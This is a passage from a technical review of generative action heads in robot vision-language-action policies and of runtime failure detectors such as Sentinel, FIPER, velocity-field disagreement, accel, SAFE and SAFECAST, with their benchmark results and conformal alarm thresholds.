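Zhang and colleagues partly restored it by changing how training pairs noise with actions. The pairing is normally random, but they matched each demonstrated action with a nearby noise sample, so that different modes came to occupy different parts of the noise space. In Push-T, the share of rollouts taking the neglected direction rose from 2.4% to 35%, while the average score stayed at 95%.

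In some other tasks, restoring the modes may have made the policy less reliable. In a simulated task with four modes, success fell from 87% to 73%, and the mode that had been missing worked in only 40% of attempts. When a humanoid robot had to put fruit on a plate, success fell from 75% to 60%, but with only 20 rollouts per policy, the difference could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think the restored modes needed more training. Some failures could also come from actions between modes, but success rates don't show which cause was responsible.

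The topological result therefore probably explains few of the failures of small single-task policies, because many of them use only one mode. Large VLA policies may differ because they learn from many operators and tasks, but Pan and colleagues leave open how many modes remain after such training. One could test this by placing an obstacle in front of a VLA-controlled robot, drawing thousands of action chunks from one observation, and counting how many go left, go right or hit the obstacle.

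### Why refinement steps help

If generative heads rarely benefit from representing several modes, their advantage on precise tasks must come from something else. Pan and colleagues first checked whether variety in the demonstrations could explain it. On data where flow matching had an advantage, it succeeded in 78% of rollouts and regression in 58%. When they replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a deterministic policy, the rates were 72% and 64%. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variety may explain part of the advantage, but not all of it.

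Next they separated three features of flow matching: learning a distribution of actions, adding noise during training, and computing the action in several steps that each have their own training target. Their "minimal iterative policy" keeps only the last two. Its first pass predicts an action, and its second pass takes a scaled-down copy of that prediction and outputs a corrected action. In training, the second pass instead receives the demonstrated action mixed with a little noise, which teaches it to correct an imperfect first prediction. The policy uses no randomness at run time.

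This two-step policy did about as well as flow matching with nine steps. When Pan and colleagues used both methods to fine-tune $\pi_0$, the scores were within two percentage points of each other on all four LIBERO suites. Training with noise but without the second step gave roughly the same results as regression, and adding the second step without the noise did worse than regression.

Soh and Lim's precision result explains only part of these findings, although they say it explains them. It shows why a head that starts from widely spread noise needs several steps to concentrate its actions. It doesn't apply to regression or the minimal iterative policy, because each always gives the same action for the same observation and so has no spread to concentrate. Yet the iterative policy does better than regression on precise tasks, so refinement must have some benefit besides concentrating the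 noise.

Pan and colleagues found one possible benefit of flow matching and the iterative policy. When they disturbed the robot slightly so that it left the demonstrated path, these two methods stayed closer than regression to the actions that demonstrators had used in similar states, even though all three predicted held-out demonstrations about equally accurately. In a Push-T example, a flow policy with too few steps planned a path straight into the block, and with more steps it went around the side. Pan and colleagues say that the mechanism is still unknown.

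### Familiar scenes and new ones

Because Soh and Lim assume perfect perception, their theorems can't explain why a policy gets worse when the scene changes. When LIBERO-PRO moved objects, for example, the noise stayed the same, and nothing suggests that the new layouts had more separate modes. Replay remains the better explanation for those failures.

The two accounts could still interact. An unfamiliar image might weaken the head's response to noise, or make it split its samples between motions it would never normally mix. The novelty of the scene would then cause more invalid actions between modes. One sign would be a wider spread among the actions a policy samples from a single observation, which a monitor can measure while the robot is working.

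## Sentinel and its successors: detecting failure from the policy's own samples

A generative policy can produce many action chunks from one observation, and a wide spread among them may be a warning sign. A failure detector uses such signs to raise an alarm while the robot is still moving, early enough for someone to step in. It should rarely raise one during a successful rollout. It also has to detect kinds of failure that nobody has recorded, because causing failures on purpose can damage the robot and no dataset would cover every possible failure. Most such detectors therefore learn only from successful rollouts.

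### Scores and alarm levels

A detector scores each moment of a rollout, and a higher score means failure is more likely. ROC-AUC measures how well these scores separate failures from successes, without depending on a particular alarm threshold. Suppose three failed rollouts have peak scores of 9, 7 and 4, and four successful ones have peak scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1. The failure has the higher score in eleven of the twelve possible failure-success pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the ROC-AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scores would give an ROC-AUC of 0.5 on average.

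A robot also needs an alarm level, and conformal prediction can set one from successful rollouts alone. With $M$ such rollouts and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the designers sort the peak scores from lowest to highest and use the one at rank

$$r=\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

With nine successes and a permitted false-alarm rate of 20%, the alarm level is the eighth-lowest score. The score of a tenth success under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 10. Small calibration sets can't support strict limits. With ten successes, even using the highest score as the alarm level gives a false-alarm rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

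This reasoning assumes that deployment resembles calibration. A new tablecloth may raise the scores of rollouts that still succeed, in which case the limit on false alarms no longer holds. The limit also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any failures, because the calculation doesn't include failures.

### Sentinel: comparing overlapping chunks

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, a monitor for diffusion policies. Its first part is a consistency score called STAC, which uses the overlap between consecutive action chunks. If a policy predicts 16 actions and executes 8 before taking a new observation, the last 8 actions of the old chunk and the first 8 of the new one cover the same time steps. These predictions should agree when the rollout is going well.

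Comparing a single old chunk with a single new one would be misleading. A policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may happen to draw a left-hand path first and a right-hand path next. STAC instead draws a batch of chunks each time and measures the distance between the two batches. One of the measures that Agia and colleagues use is the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

$$D^2=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)].$$

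Here $x$ and $x'$ are overlapping actions from the old batch, $y$ and $y'$ are from the new one, and $\kappa$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical motions and approaches 0 for very different ones. $D^2$ is about 0 when half of each batch goes left and half goes right, and close to 2 when the old batch goes entirely left and the new one entirely right.

STAC adds up these distances from the start of the rollout, so mild jitter can also trigger the alarm if it lasts long enough. It sets the alarm threshold from the totals in successful rollouts.

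A policy can also fail while acting consistently, for example by standing still or carrying an object steadily to the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model writes out its reasoning about the robot's progress, then answers "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled robot needs less urgent attention than an erratic one. Sentinel raises an alarm when either the vision-language model or the consistency check detects a failure.

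### What Sentinel caught

In one test, two simulated mobile robots closed a box, which sometimes had unfamiliar dimensions. In another, a real robot pushed a chair.

| Detector | Box: failures caught | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures caught | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

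The chair results come from only ten failures and ten successes. In the box test, adding the vision-language model lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%, because STAC already caught almost every failure and the model mainly added false alarms. The model was much more useful in tests where the policy usually failed in a consistent way. STAC alone caught 44% of those failures and the combination caught 93%, but the combination also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

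In the box test, Agia and colleagues also tried three detectors that measure how much the robot's observations differ from those in the calibration rollouts. With familiar boxes, these detectors raised false alarms in only 2–5% of successes. When the boxes were unlike those used for calibration, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but all three detectors raised an alarm in every success, compared with 7% of successes for STAC.

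STAC's running total keeps growing even when nothing is wrong. A successful rollout stops when the task is done, but a failed one usually continues to the time limit, so it may reach the alarm level just by lasting longer. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared running totals with sums over a short recent window. The totals sometimes improved accuracy, mainly on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes, but they raised alarms much later. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes monitors that detect "impending" failures. The original Sentinel paper makes the more modest claim that Sentinel detects failures as they occur, which fits a running total better.

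### FAIL-Detect and FIPER: learning from successful rollouts

FAIL-Detect uses only the policy's observations, not its actions. As Römer and colleagues describe it, the method trains a flow-matching network to turn random noise into the policy's internal encodings of observations from successful rollouts. At run time, it runs this flow backwards from the current encoding to get a noise vector, whose squared length is the score, called logpZO. The score should be unusually high when the encoding is unlike those from successful rollouts.

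FAIL-Detect scores each moment separately. When Römer and colleagues used logpZO this way, it raised false alarms in most successful rollouts. Summing the scores over a recent window removed many of these alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

FIPER flags a failure only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed, on observation encodings from successful rollouts. The trained network's error tends to be larger on encodings unlike those it was trained on.

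To measure uncertainty about actions, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks and divides the predicted gripper positions into bins. For each future moment and direction of movement, it calculates the entropy, which measures how widely the samples are spread across the bins. The entropy is 1 bit if the samples are split evenly between two bins, however far apart, and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. The sum over all future moments is the action-chunk entropy (ACE). Variance would be less suitable because it rises when two clear routes lie far apart.

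Römer and colleagues tested single-task diffusion and flow-matching policies on three simulated tasks and two real ones. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. FIPER scored 0.78, ACE alone 0.74, logpZO 0.69 and STAC 0.68. FIPER took an average of 30% of the time limit to catch a failure, compared with 42% for STAC.

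These averages don't show FIPER's high rate of false alarms. The version with the best results, which uses an alarm level that changes over time and has no conformal guarantee, caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successes. A conformal version cut false alarms to 16% but caught only 72% of failures. Requiring only one of the two signals, with the time-varying alarm level, caught every failure but raised an alarm in 95% of successes. Römer and colleagues also chose each detector's window and type of alarm level by its results on these same five tasks, so all the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

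### Comparing two velocity fields

Repeated samples show how much a policy's actions vary, but not whether they vary because the demonstrations support several good actions or because the policy has learned too little about the situation. In the second case, another network trained on the same data might act differently. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) use this idea to isolate uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. They fine-tune one base policy twice on the same data in different orders, then compare the two copies' velocity fields.

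Let $p_i^\tau$ be copy $i$'s distribution of half-finished chunks at flow time $\tau$. Both copies start from the same noise, so the distributions are identical at $\tau=0$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are later, and it grows at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\mathrm{KL}(p_1^\tau\|p_2^\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{p_1^\tau}\big[(v_1-v_2)\cdot(\nabla\log p_1^\tau-\nabla\log p_2^\tau)\big].$$

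Flow matching mixes noise and action as $A^\tau=\tau A^1+(1-\tau)A^0$, and for this mixture the velocity determines the gradient:

$$\nabla\log p_i^\tau(A)=\frac{\tau\,v_i(A)-A}{1-\tau}.$$

When one gradient is subtracted from the other, $A$ cancels. Adding up the growth from $\tau=0$ to $\tau=1$ then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|p_2)=\int_0^1\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_1^\tau}\big[\|v_1-v_2\|^2\big]\,d\tau .$$

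So the gap between the velocity fields shows how much the two copies' final actions differ, without computing the probability of an action. Römer and colleagues call their estimate of this quantity velocity-field disagreement (VFD). If both copies go left half the time and right half the time in the same way, the fields match and VFD is near zero, even though the samples are widely spread.

VFD reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus and 0.73 on three real-robot tasks. Its average over these and Push-T was 0.72, eight percentage points above logpZO, the best alternative. Most of the advantage came from fewer false alarms. VFD raised no alarm on 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for FIPER's unfamiliarity score.

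VFD needs a second trained copy of the policy and takes extra time at each decision. The next table shows the trade-off on the real robot.

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two copies | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two copies, one sample, one point on the path | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One copy and a randomly altered version of it | 0.68 | 29 ms |

The cheapest version needs no second round of training and loses only 5 points compared with the standard two copies.

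*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) also works from a single trained policy. Its method, CoMP, estimates which alternative last-layer weights would fit the training data about equally well, then calculates how much the action chunk varies across them. CoMP corrects an error in an earlier method, BayesDiff, which in effect treats the weights as if they changed independently at every refinement step. With $T$ steps, each step contributes an error of size about $1/T$. If these errors are independent, their total variance is about $T\times 1/T^2=1/T$, so the estimated uncertainty shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. But the weights are actually the same at every step, so the errors can accumulate instead of averaging out.

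In simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered only 6–23% of the variance that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues obtained by running thousands of alternative networks. CoMP's estimate was within 0.2% of that variance, but its advantage in failure detection was smaller. The better of CoMP's two versions had the highest accuracy, 0.79, on nine LIBERO-90 tasks, but only matched the best alternative on another benchmark. It also took 1.85 seconds per decision with $\pi_{0.5}$. Even the fastest single-policy method in the comparison took half a second, which is too slow for a robot that computes a new chunk every 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, as $\pi_0$ does.

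### Measuring how the path bends

A much cheaper score comes from the path that a flow-matching head follows from noise to action. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, start from the fact that the velocity always points towards the average of the final chunks that are still possible:

$$v=\frac{m-A^\tau}{1-\tau},\qquad m=\mathbb{E}[A^1\mid A^\tau].$$

If only one chunk is possible, $m$ stays fixed and the path is a straight line at constant speed. To see what happens otherwise, one can differentiate along the path, where $dA^\tau/d\tau=v$:

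$$\frac{dv}{d\tau}=\frac{m'-v}{1-\tau}+\frac{m-A^\tau}{(1-\tau)^2}=\frac{m'}{1-\tau}.$$

Here $m'$ is the rate at which $m$ changes. The two terms containing $v$ cancel, so the velocity changes only when $m$ does. In Soh and Lim's kitchen island example, the path would first head for the average of the left and right routes, which runs through the island, and then bend as the half-finished chunk began to resemble one of them.

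The score, called accel, adds up the changes in velocity over the first $p$ refinement steps and divides by the average speed. If $v_k$ is the velocity at step $k$ and $\bar{s}$ the average speed, the score is

$$\text{accel}_p=\frac{1}{\bar{s}}\sum_{k=2}^{p}\|v_k-v_{k-1}\|,\qquad \bar{s}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\|v_k\|.$$

The policy computes these velocities anyway, so accel needs no extra samples or training. Rao and colleagues stop computing accel just before the end of the path, where division by $1-\tau$ magnifies small numerical errors. They prove that accel rises with the spread of possible actions only when that spread is small. They also compared accel with the spread of repeated samples for four VLA policies and a toy model. The rank correlation was always positive, between 0.38 and 0.83 for the full path.

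They then compared accel with other scores on four VLA policies and two benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa (a set of simulated kitchen tasks). Every detector used the same alarm rule, which ignores small rises above the usual score and adds larger ones to a running total that drops when the score does. The alarm threshold was the 46th-lowest of 50 peak totals from successful rollouts, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The table gives the share of failures caught.

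| Score | Extra cost | $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO | $\pi_{0.5}$ on RoboCasa | Average of all eight settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accel | None | 85% | 49% | 66% |
| STAC | 32 samples per decision | 90% | 6% | 60% |
| ACE | 32 samples per decision | 85% | 30% | 55% |
| FIPER | 32 samples and training on successes | 81% | 33% | 55% |
| logpZO | Training on successes | 38% | 36% | 41% |

SAFE, which needs examples of failure for training, averaged 68%.

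STAC almost completely failed with $\pi_{0.5}$ on RoboCasa because the policy executed each chunk in full before computing the next, which left no overlap between chunks to compare. Excluding that setting, STAC and accel both average 68%, so repeated sampling offers no clear advantage over accel, which needs no extra samples. The results for FIPER are less conclusive because the comparison used a common alarm rule instead of the one its designers chose.

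Rollout length may still influence these results. On LIBERO, $\pi_{0.5}$'s successes lasted 15.5 chunks on average, while its failures ran to limits of 28, 30 or 52 chunks. A timer set from the length of successful rollouts would also catch many of these failures, though probably later than accel, whose alarms typically came 19 chunks before the end. A timer would be a useful baseline for every detector in the table.

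### When the policy is confidently wrong

All the action-based scores may miss a policy that replays a memorised motion, because they assume that a failing policy produces inconsistent or widely spread actions. In work by He and colleagues, a Diffusion Policy closely followed a training motion even in unfamiliar scenes. If its samples all follow that motion, STAC, ACE and accel should stay low while the arm reaches for an empty spot. VFD could also miss the failure, because two copies of the policy trained on the same demonstrations may have memorised the same motion.

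Rao and colleagues found a failure of this kind, in which a policy that had to turn off a burner turned on a different one while accel stayed low. They attribute the mistake to the vision-language model misreading the instruction, which drawing more actions would not reveal. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found a related gap when they made instructions to $\pi_{0.5}$ progressively vaguer. Estimates based on the ordinary last layer hardly changed, but nearly all the estimates rose when they added the policy's encodings of the images and instruction to the calculation.

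VFD's accuracy on LIBERO-Plus suggests that many failures in changed scenes involve disagreement, so confident replay probably can't explain all of them. But some alarms may be reactions to a failure that has already happened. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, accel stayed low until a pitcher slipped from the gripper, then rose sharply. Similarly, a robot that confidently closes its gripper on air may become uncertain only when it sees that the gripper is empty. Detection rates over whole rollouts can't show whether the disagreement came before or after the failure. Testing this would require moving the target and recording the score before the gripper closes.

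Some evidence suggests that disagreement can appear before failure. Römer and colleagues measured VFD on the initial images of ten long LIBERO tasks, before the robot had moved. Tasks with higher VFD tended to have lower success rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 in magnitude across three policies. However, these tasks were mostly missing from the policies' initial training, so the result may not apply to a familiar task with a moved object.

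Detectors that examine observations have a better chance of catching replay in a visibly changed scene, but they also tend to raise alarms when the familiar motion still works, as the lookup table's OOD flag did at its strict setting. FIPER avoids many of these alarms by raising one only when the actions are also uncertain, so it should miss confident replay. Sentinel's vision-language model could detect that the arm is making no progress, though perhaps only after the gripper has closed.

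### When more than one action is right

STAC can also give a high score when several actions are correct. Suppose a policy at the kitchen island samples ten paths to the left and ten to the right, then executes one of the left-hand paths. At the next decision, all twenty samples go left. The robot has made no mistake, but STAC measures a large change between the two batches. Römer and colleagues describe this as a weakness of STAC in tasks with many valid choices. ACE handles this case better because two tight groups of paths have low entropy.

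Like STAC, the accel score can cause false alarms when the policy has several options. In a simulated obstacle course, Rao and colleagues found high scores where the policy could choose between several routes. Calibration limits these false alarms if the successful rollouts include similar choices, but it does so by raising the alarm threshold, so real failures may go undetected.

In theory, such choices don't affect VFD as long as each copy of the policy keeps all the options. But in Zhang and colleagues' Push-T experiment, the direction a policy favored depended on its random seed. Two copies that favored opposite directions would disagree strongly even though both were right. VFD's accuracy was lowest on Push-T, at 0.64, but Römer and colleagues didn't test whether this kind of disagreement was the cause, and every other detector did worse on that task. They trained their Push-T policies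 from scratch. Copies fine-tuned from a shared base policy may be more likely to favor the same direction.

Many of accel's false alarms came when the robot dropped an object and picked it up again, or stalled briefly before continuing. These alarms count as false because the task eventually succeeded, but a person supervising the robot might still want to know about such events.

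## SAFE and SAFECAST: detecting failure from the network's internal state

When a policy confidently repeats the wrong motion, its samples agree, so detectors that compare samples can miss the failure. *SAFE* instead trains a small classifier on the network's internal activations, using rollouts labelled as successes or failures.

The argument for training on failures is that novelty alone is a poor predictor of failure for a VLA policy, which constantly encounters new instructions and rooms and often succeeds anyway. Collecting rollouts and training a separate detector for every new task would be impractical, so *SAFE* looks for signs of failure that are the same across tasks.

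### The failure zone

*SAFE* recorded the final-layer activations of $\pi_0$-FAST on LIBERO-10, the suite of ten longer tasks, and plotted them with t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that similar points tend to lie together. The algorithm had no information about success or failure, yet activations from failing rollouts gathered in one region, which *SAFE* calls the "failure zone", whatever the task. In one rollout, the activations stayed outside this zone until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

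$\pi_0$ showed a similar pattern on LIBERO. But $\pi_0$-FAST mostly failed there in one way, with unstable actions that sent the arm into odd poses and out of the camera's view, so its failure zone may partly reflect images with no arm in them. OpenVLA more often froze or shook in place, and its failures formed many small clusters instead of one zone. On a real robot with more varied tasks, the plot showed no clear separation. Detection may still be possible in such cases, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a classifier could use, but a single failure zone exists only for some policies and tasks.

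### Two small probes

A probe is a small network that takes another network's activations as input. SAFE condenses the final layer's activations into one vector $e_t$ at each decision and feeds it to one of two probes. The first, SAFE-MLP, scores each moment separately and keeps a running total:

$$s_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_k)\big).$$

Here $g$ is a two-layer network and $\sigma$ maps its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total towards its maximum, $t$, in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. The second probe, SAFE-LSTM, is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next and outputs a single score between 0 and 1. Either probe adds less than a millisecond per decision.

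The only label is whether the whole rollout succeeded. Every moment of a failed rollout therefore counts as failing, including a normal reach at the start and everything after the robot has dropped the object. Such labels are easy to collect, but Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that a probe trained on them learns to recognize failed rollouts rather than rollouts that are about to fail. Their own probe, VLA-TUG, learns from the part of each failed rollout before the failure. On unseen tasks, it improved their measure of early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative.

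SAFE's alarm level changes during the rollout. Conformal prediction sets it from successful rollouts as

$$\delta_t=\mu_t+h_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is their average score at step $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. The margin is wide enough that a new success should stay below the line throughout with probability $1-\alpha$. SAFE-MLP needs a moving line because its score, like STAC's, is a running total. A total of 5 might be alarming at step 10 and normal at step 50. The method assumes, however, that step 50 means roughly the same thing in every rollout. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a constant threshold instead, because rollouts of some tasks, such as one with a drawer, vary greatly in length.

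### Results on unseen tasks

For LIBERO-10, the researchers collected 50 rollouts per task from each of three policies, trained the probes on seven tasks and held out the other three. In SimplerEnv, they used a reproduction of $\pi_0$ on two robots, with four tasks each, and held out one task per robot. They also ran $\pi_0$-FAST on a real arm, collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, and held out three of the tasks.

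Failed LIBERO rollouts last longer than successful ones, so a detector could tell them apart by elapsed time alone. To prevent this, the researchers compared scores at the length of each task's shortest rollout. The table gives ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance. The average covers only the simulated tests.

| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO | $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | $\pi_0$, LIBERO | $\pi_0$, SimplerEnv | Average | $\pi_0$-FAST, real arm |
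|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 64.2 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 58.7 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 | 59.5 |
| STAC with one sample | – | 81.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 73.7 | 38.0 |
| LogpZO | 52.9 | 83.1 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 52.2 |
| Spread of gripper commands | 64.5 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 70.8 | – |
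| Spread of whole actions | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 67.9 | 70.8 | – |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 55.2 | 84.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 60.3 |
| Entropy of clustered samples | 51.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 69.4 | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.9 | 83.8 | 74.3 | 52.8 | 67.5 | 53.9 |
| RND | 46.9 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 45.8 |
| STAC | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 | – |
| Least likely action token | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – | 61.6 | 48.6 |

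SAFE-MLP has the best average but doesn't lead in every column. STAC did best with $\pi_0$-FAST, and the spread of gripper commands did best with $\pi_0$ on LIBERO. SAFE-MLP's four-point lead over nearest neighbours comes mostly from SimplerEnv. On the three LIBERO columns alone, the lead is less than one point.

STAC, which compares overlapping batches of sampled actions, was near chance with $\pi_0$ on LIBERO. It had 10 samples per decision, compared with 256 in the original work, but its one-sample version scored 69.4, so having too few samples probably isn't the whole explanation. The averages for both versions leave out OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time and so produces no overlap. SAFE-MLP averages 79.5 on the other three columns.

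SAFE-MLP carried over to new tasks better than the Mahalanobis distance or LogpZO. Between seen and unseen tasks, its average in simulation fell only from 81.4 to 78.0, while the Mahalanobis distance fell from 80.3 to 67.5 and LogpZO from 79.7 to 71.0. The table doesn't directly test the claim that novelty alone predicts failure poorly, because the novelty detectors also learned from failures. For LogpZO and RND, the researchers trained one model on successes and another on failures, then compared the two scores.

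On the real arm, SAFE-MLP scored 86.8 on seen tasks and 64.2 on unseen ones. The unseen-task score was the highest of any method tested on the arm, but it means a randomly chosen successful run got a higher failure score than a randomly chosen failed run about a third of the time. The researchers suggest that failures in the real tasks were too varied to share a pattern.

### When the alarm comes

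Annotators watched recordings of failed rollouts and marked the moment at which they would have taken over. SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before that point. With $\pi_0$-FAST on LIBERO, it had already flagged about 40% of failures after the first step. The arm has hardly moved by then, so the probe can't be reacting to a mistake. It may be responding to a task or starting layout in which this policy often fails. Such a warning would help someone decide whether to start the robot, but it isn't evidence that the probe detects errors as they develop. The labels may also make SAFE look faster than it is, because when an arm froze or kept missing a grasp, annotators marked the failure only after a few seconds or a few attempts.

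Other alarms clearly came after the failure. On the real arm, SAFE raised them once the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper. In one simulated rollout, OpenVLA missed a grasp but went on to the placing motion with an empty gripper, and SAFE flagged it too late to prevent the missed grasp. This behavior looks like replay, but it is only one example.

It's also unclear what the probes respond to. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a similar probe may be picking up image quality or task progress. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives some support for task progress, so SAFE may partly be detecting that the task isn't advancing. In one comparison, a progress signal learned without any failures came within about two points of SAFE-MLP on three of six unseen tasks, although SAFE-MLP was clearly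 better on the other three.

### SAFECAST: adding altered scenes and rewordings

SAFE trains its probe and sets its alarm threshold under ordinary conditions, and a cluttered table or an unusual instruction can shift the scores of both successes and failures. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare the detector for such shifts by rerunning the unchanged policy with distractor objects on the table, reworded instructions, or both. They record whether each run succeeds and add these rollouts to the probe's training data and the calibration data.

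Rajaprakash and colleagues tested the result on LIBERO-Plus and on a real arm with the DROID set-up, where the changes included clutter, new objects, new lighting and new tasks. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of failures caught. The "area" columns give ROC-AUC.

| Setting | F1, always predicting failure | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST |
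|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| $\pi_0$, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST beats SAFE in every row. Three of the four gains in area were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the largest, for OpenVLA, was not. Some of the improvement may come from training on more failures. In simulation, the ordinary training set for $\pi_0$ contained 436 successes and 16 failures, and the altered rollouts added another 15 failures.

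When Rajaprakash and colleagues added new lighting, new table textures and further rewordings to the distractors and simple paraphrases, the detector generally did worse. They also conclude that altered scenes and altered instructions work best together. Their F1 scores support this, but for $\pi_0$ in simulation the area under the curve was 0.28 with both and 0.47 with altered scenes alone.

One variant of the probe was trained entirely in simulation and used real rollouts only for calibration. For $\pi_0$ on the real arm, it reached an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real rollouts.

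### Why SAFECAST's scores look so low

SAFECAST's area covers only part of the ROC curve, so a value of 0.26 doesn't mean that a detector is worse than chance, as it would for an ordinary ROC-AUC. SAFE tries every possible threshold, so its curve covers false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. SAFECAST varies the calibration level $\alpha$ over a fixed set of values up to 0.9 and measures the area only under the points these produce. If the false-alarm rate runs from 10% to 50% over this sweep, and the detector catches 80% of failures on average in that range, the area is $0.4\times0.8=0.32$. The complete curve would have an area of at least 0.72, because the detector would also catch at least 80% of failures at every higher false-alarm rate. A detector that always predicts failure scores 0 on SAFECAST's measure, although its ordinary ROC-AUC would be 0.5.

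The two papers' figures therefore can't be compared. Even within SAFECAST, a larger area may only mean that the thresholds cover a wider range of false-alarm rates. On the real arm with $\pi_0$, changing only the calibration data for the same probe raised the area from 0.26 to 0.34.

The F1 of 0.54 for $\pi_0$ on the real arm has a different explanation, which is that SAFECAST missed many failures at most settings of $\alpha$. The 0.54 is an average over values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.1, F1 is 0.30, which means the detector probably caught only about a fifth of the failures. At 0.9, a setting that tolerates false alarms in 90% of successes, F1 rises only to 0.67, still below the 0.73 from always predicting failure. That baseline's score implies that about 58% of these test rollouts failed, which gives it a precision of 58% and a recall of 100%. It is useless in practice because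 it would interrupt every success, but F1 does not count successes that are correctly left alone.

### What the guarantees cover

SAFE's threshold, like other conformal thresholds set from successes, limits only the false alarm rate, and only if deployment resembles calibration. Unseen tasks break that assumption, and in *SAFE*'s tests false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of the five settings, including the real robot arm. They stayed close to it for OpenVLA on LIBERO and for $\pi_0$ in SimplerEnv.

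SAFECAST's calibration data include some of the changes a robot might meet, so the thresholds should suit those changes better. Any limit on the false-alarm rate still applies to the whole mixture. If half the successes come from ordinary scenes and half from cluttered ones, an overall rate of 10% could be 2% in ordinary scenes and 18% in cluttered ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

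Podolinsky and colleagues also use failures in calibration, which lets them set a target for detection. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their threshold should satisfy

$$\text{false-alarm rate}\le\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad\text{early detection rate}\ge\beta,$$

where the early detection rate is the share of failures flagged no later than the moment they occur. This requires someone to label when each calibration failure happened. Both targets held in every run for which the method certified a threshold, compared with 57–71% of runs for other detectors. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40–86% of certified runs. That is much better than the 0–21% for the other detectors, but it is no longer a guarantee.

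### What happens after an alarm

A failure alarm is useful only if the robot or a person can still act on it. The 2025 review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* reports that most VLA systems at the time had no way to detect failures or recover from them. SAFE suggests stopping the robot or handing control to a person, but its experiments included neither. SAFECAST also leaves human intervention to future work.

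In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured whether alarms come in time. They restored saved moments from simulated OpenVLA rollouts and ran the policy several times from each to find the "point of no return", the moment after which it almost never succeeds. A probe on OpenVLA's activations gave these results at three alarm thresholds.

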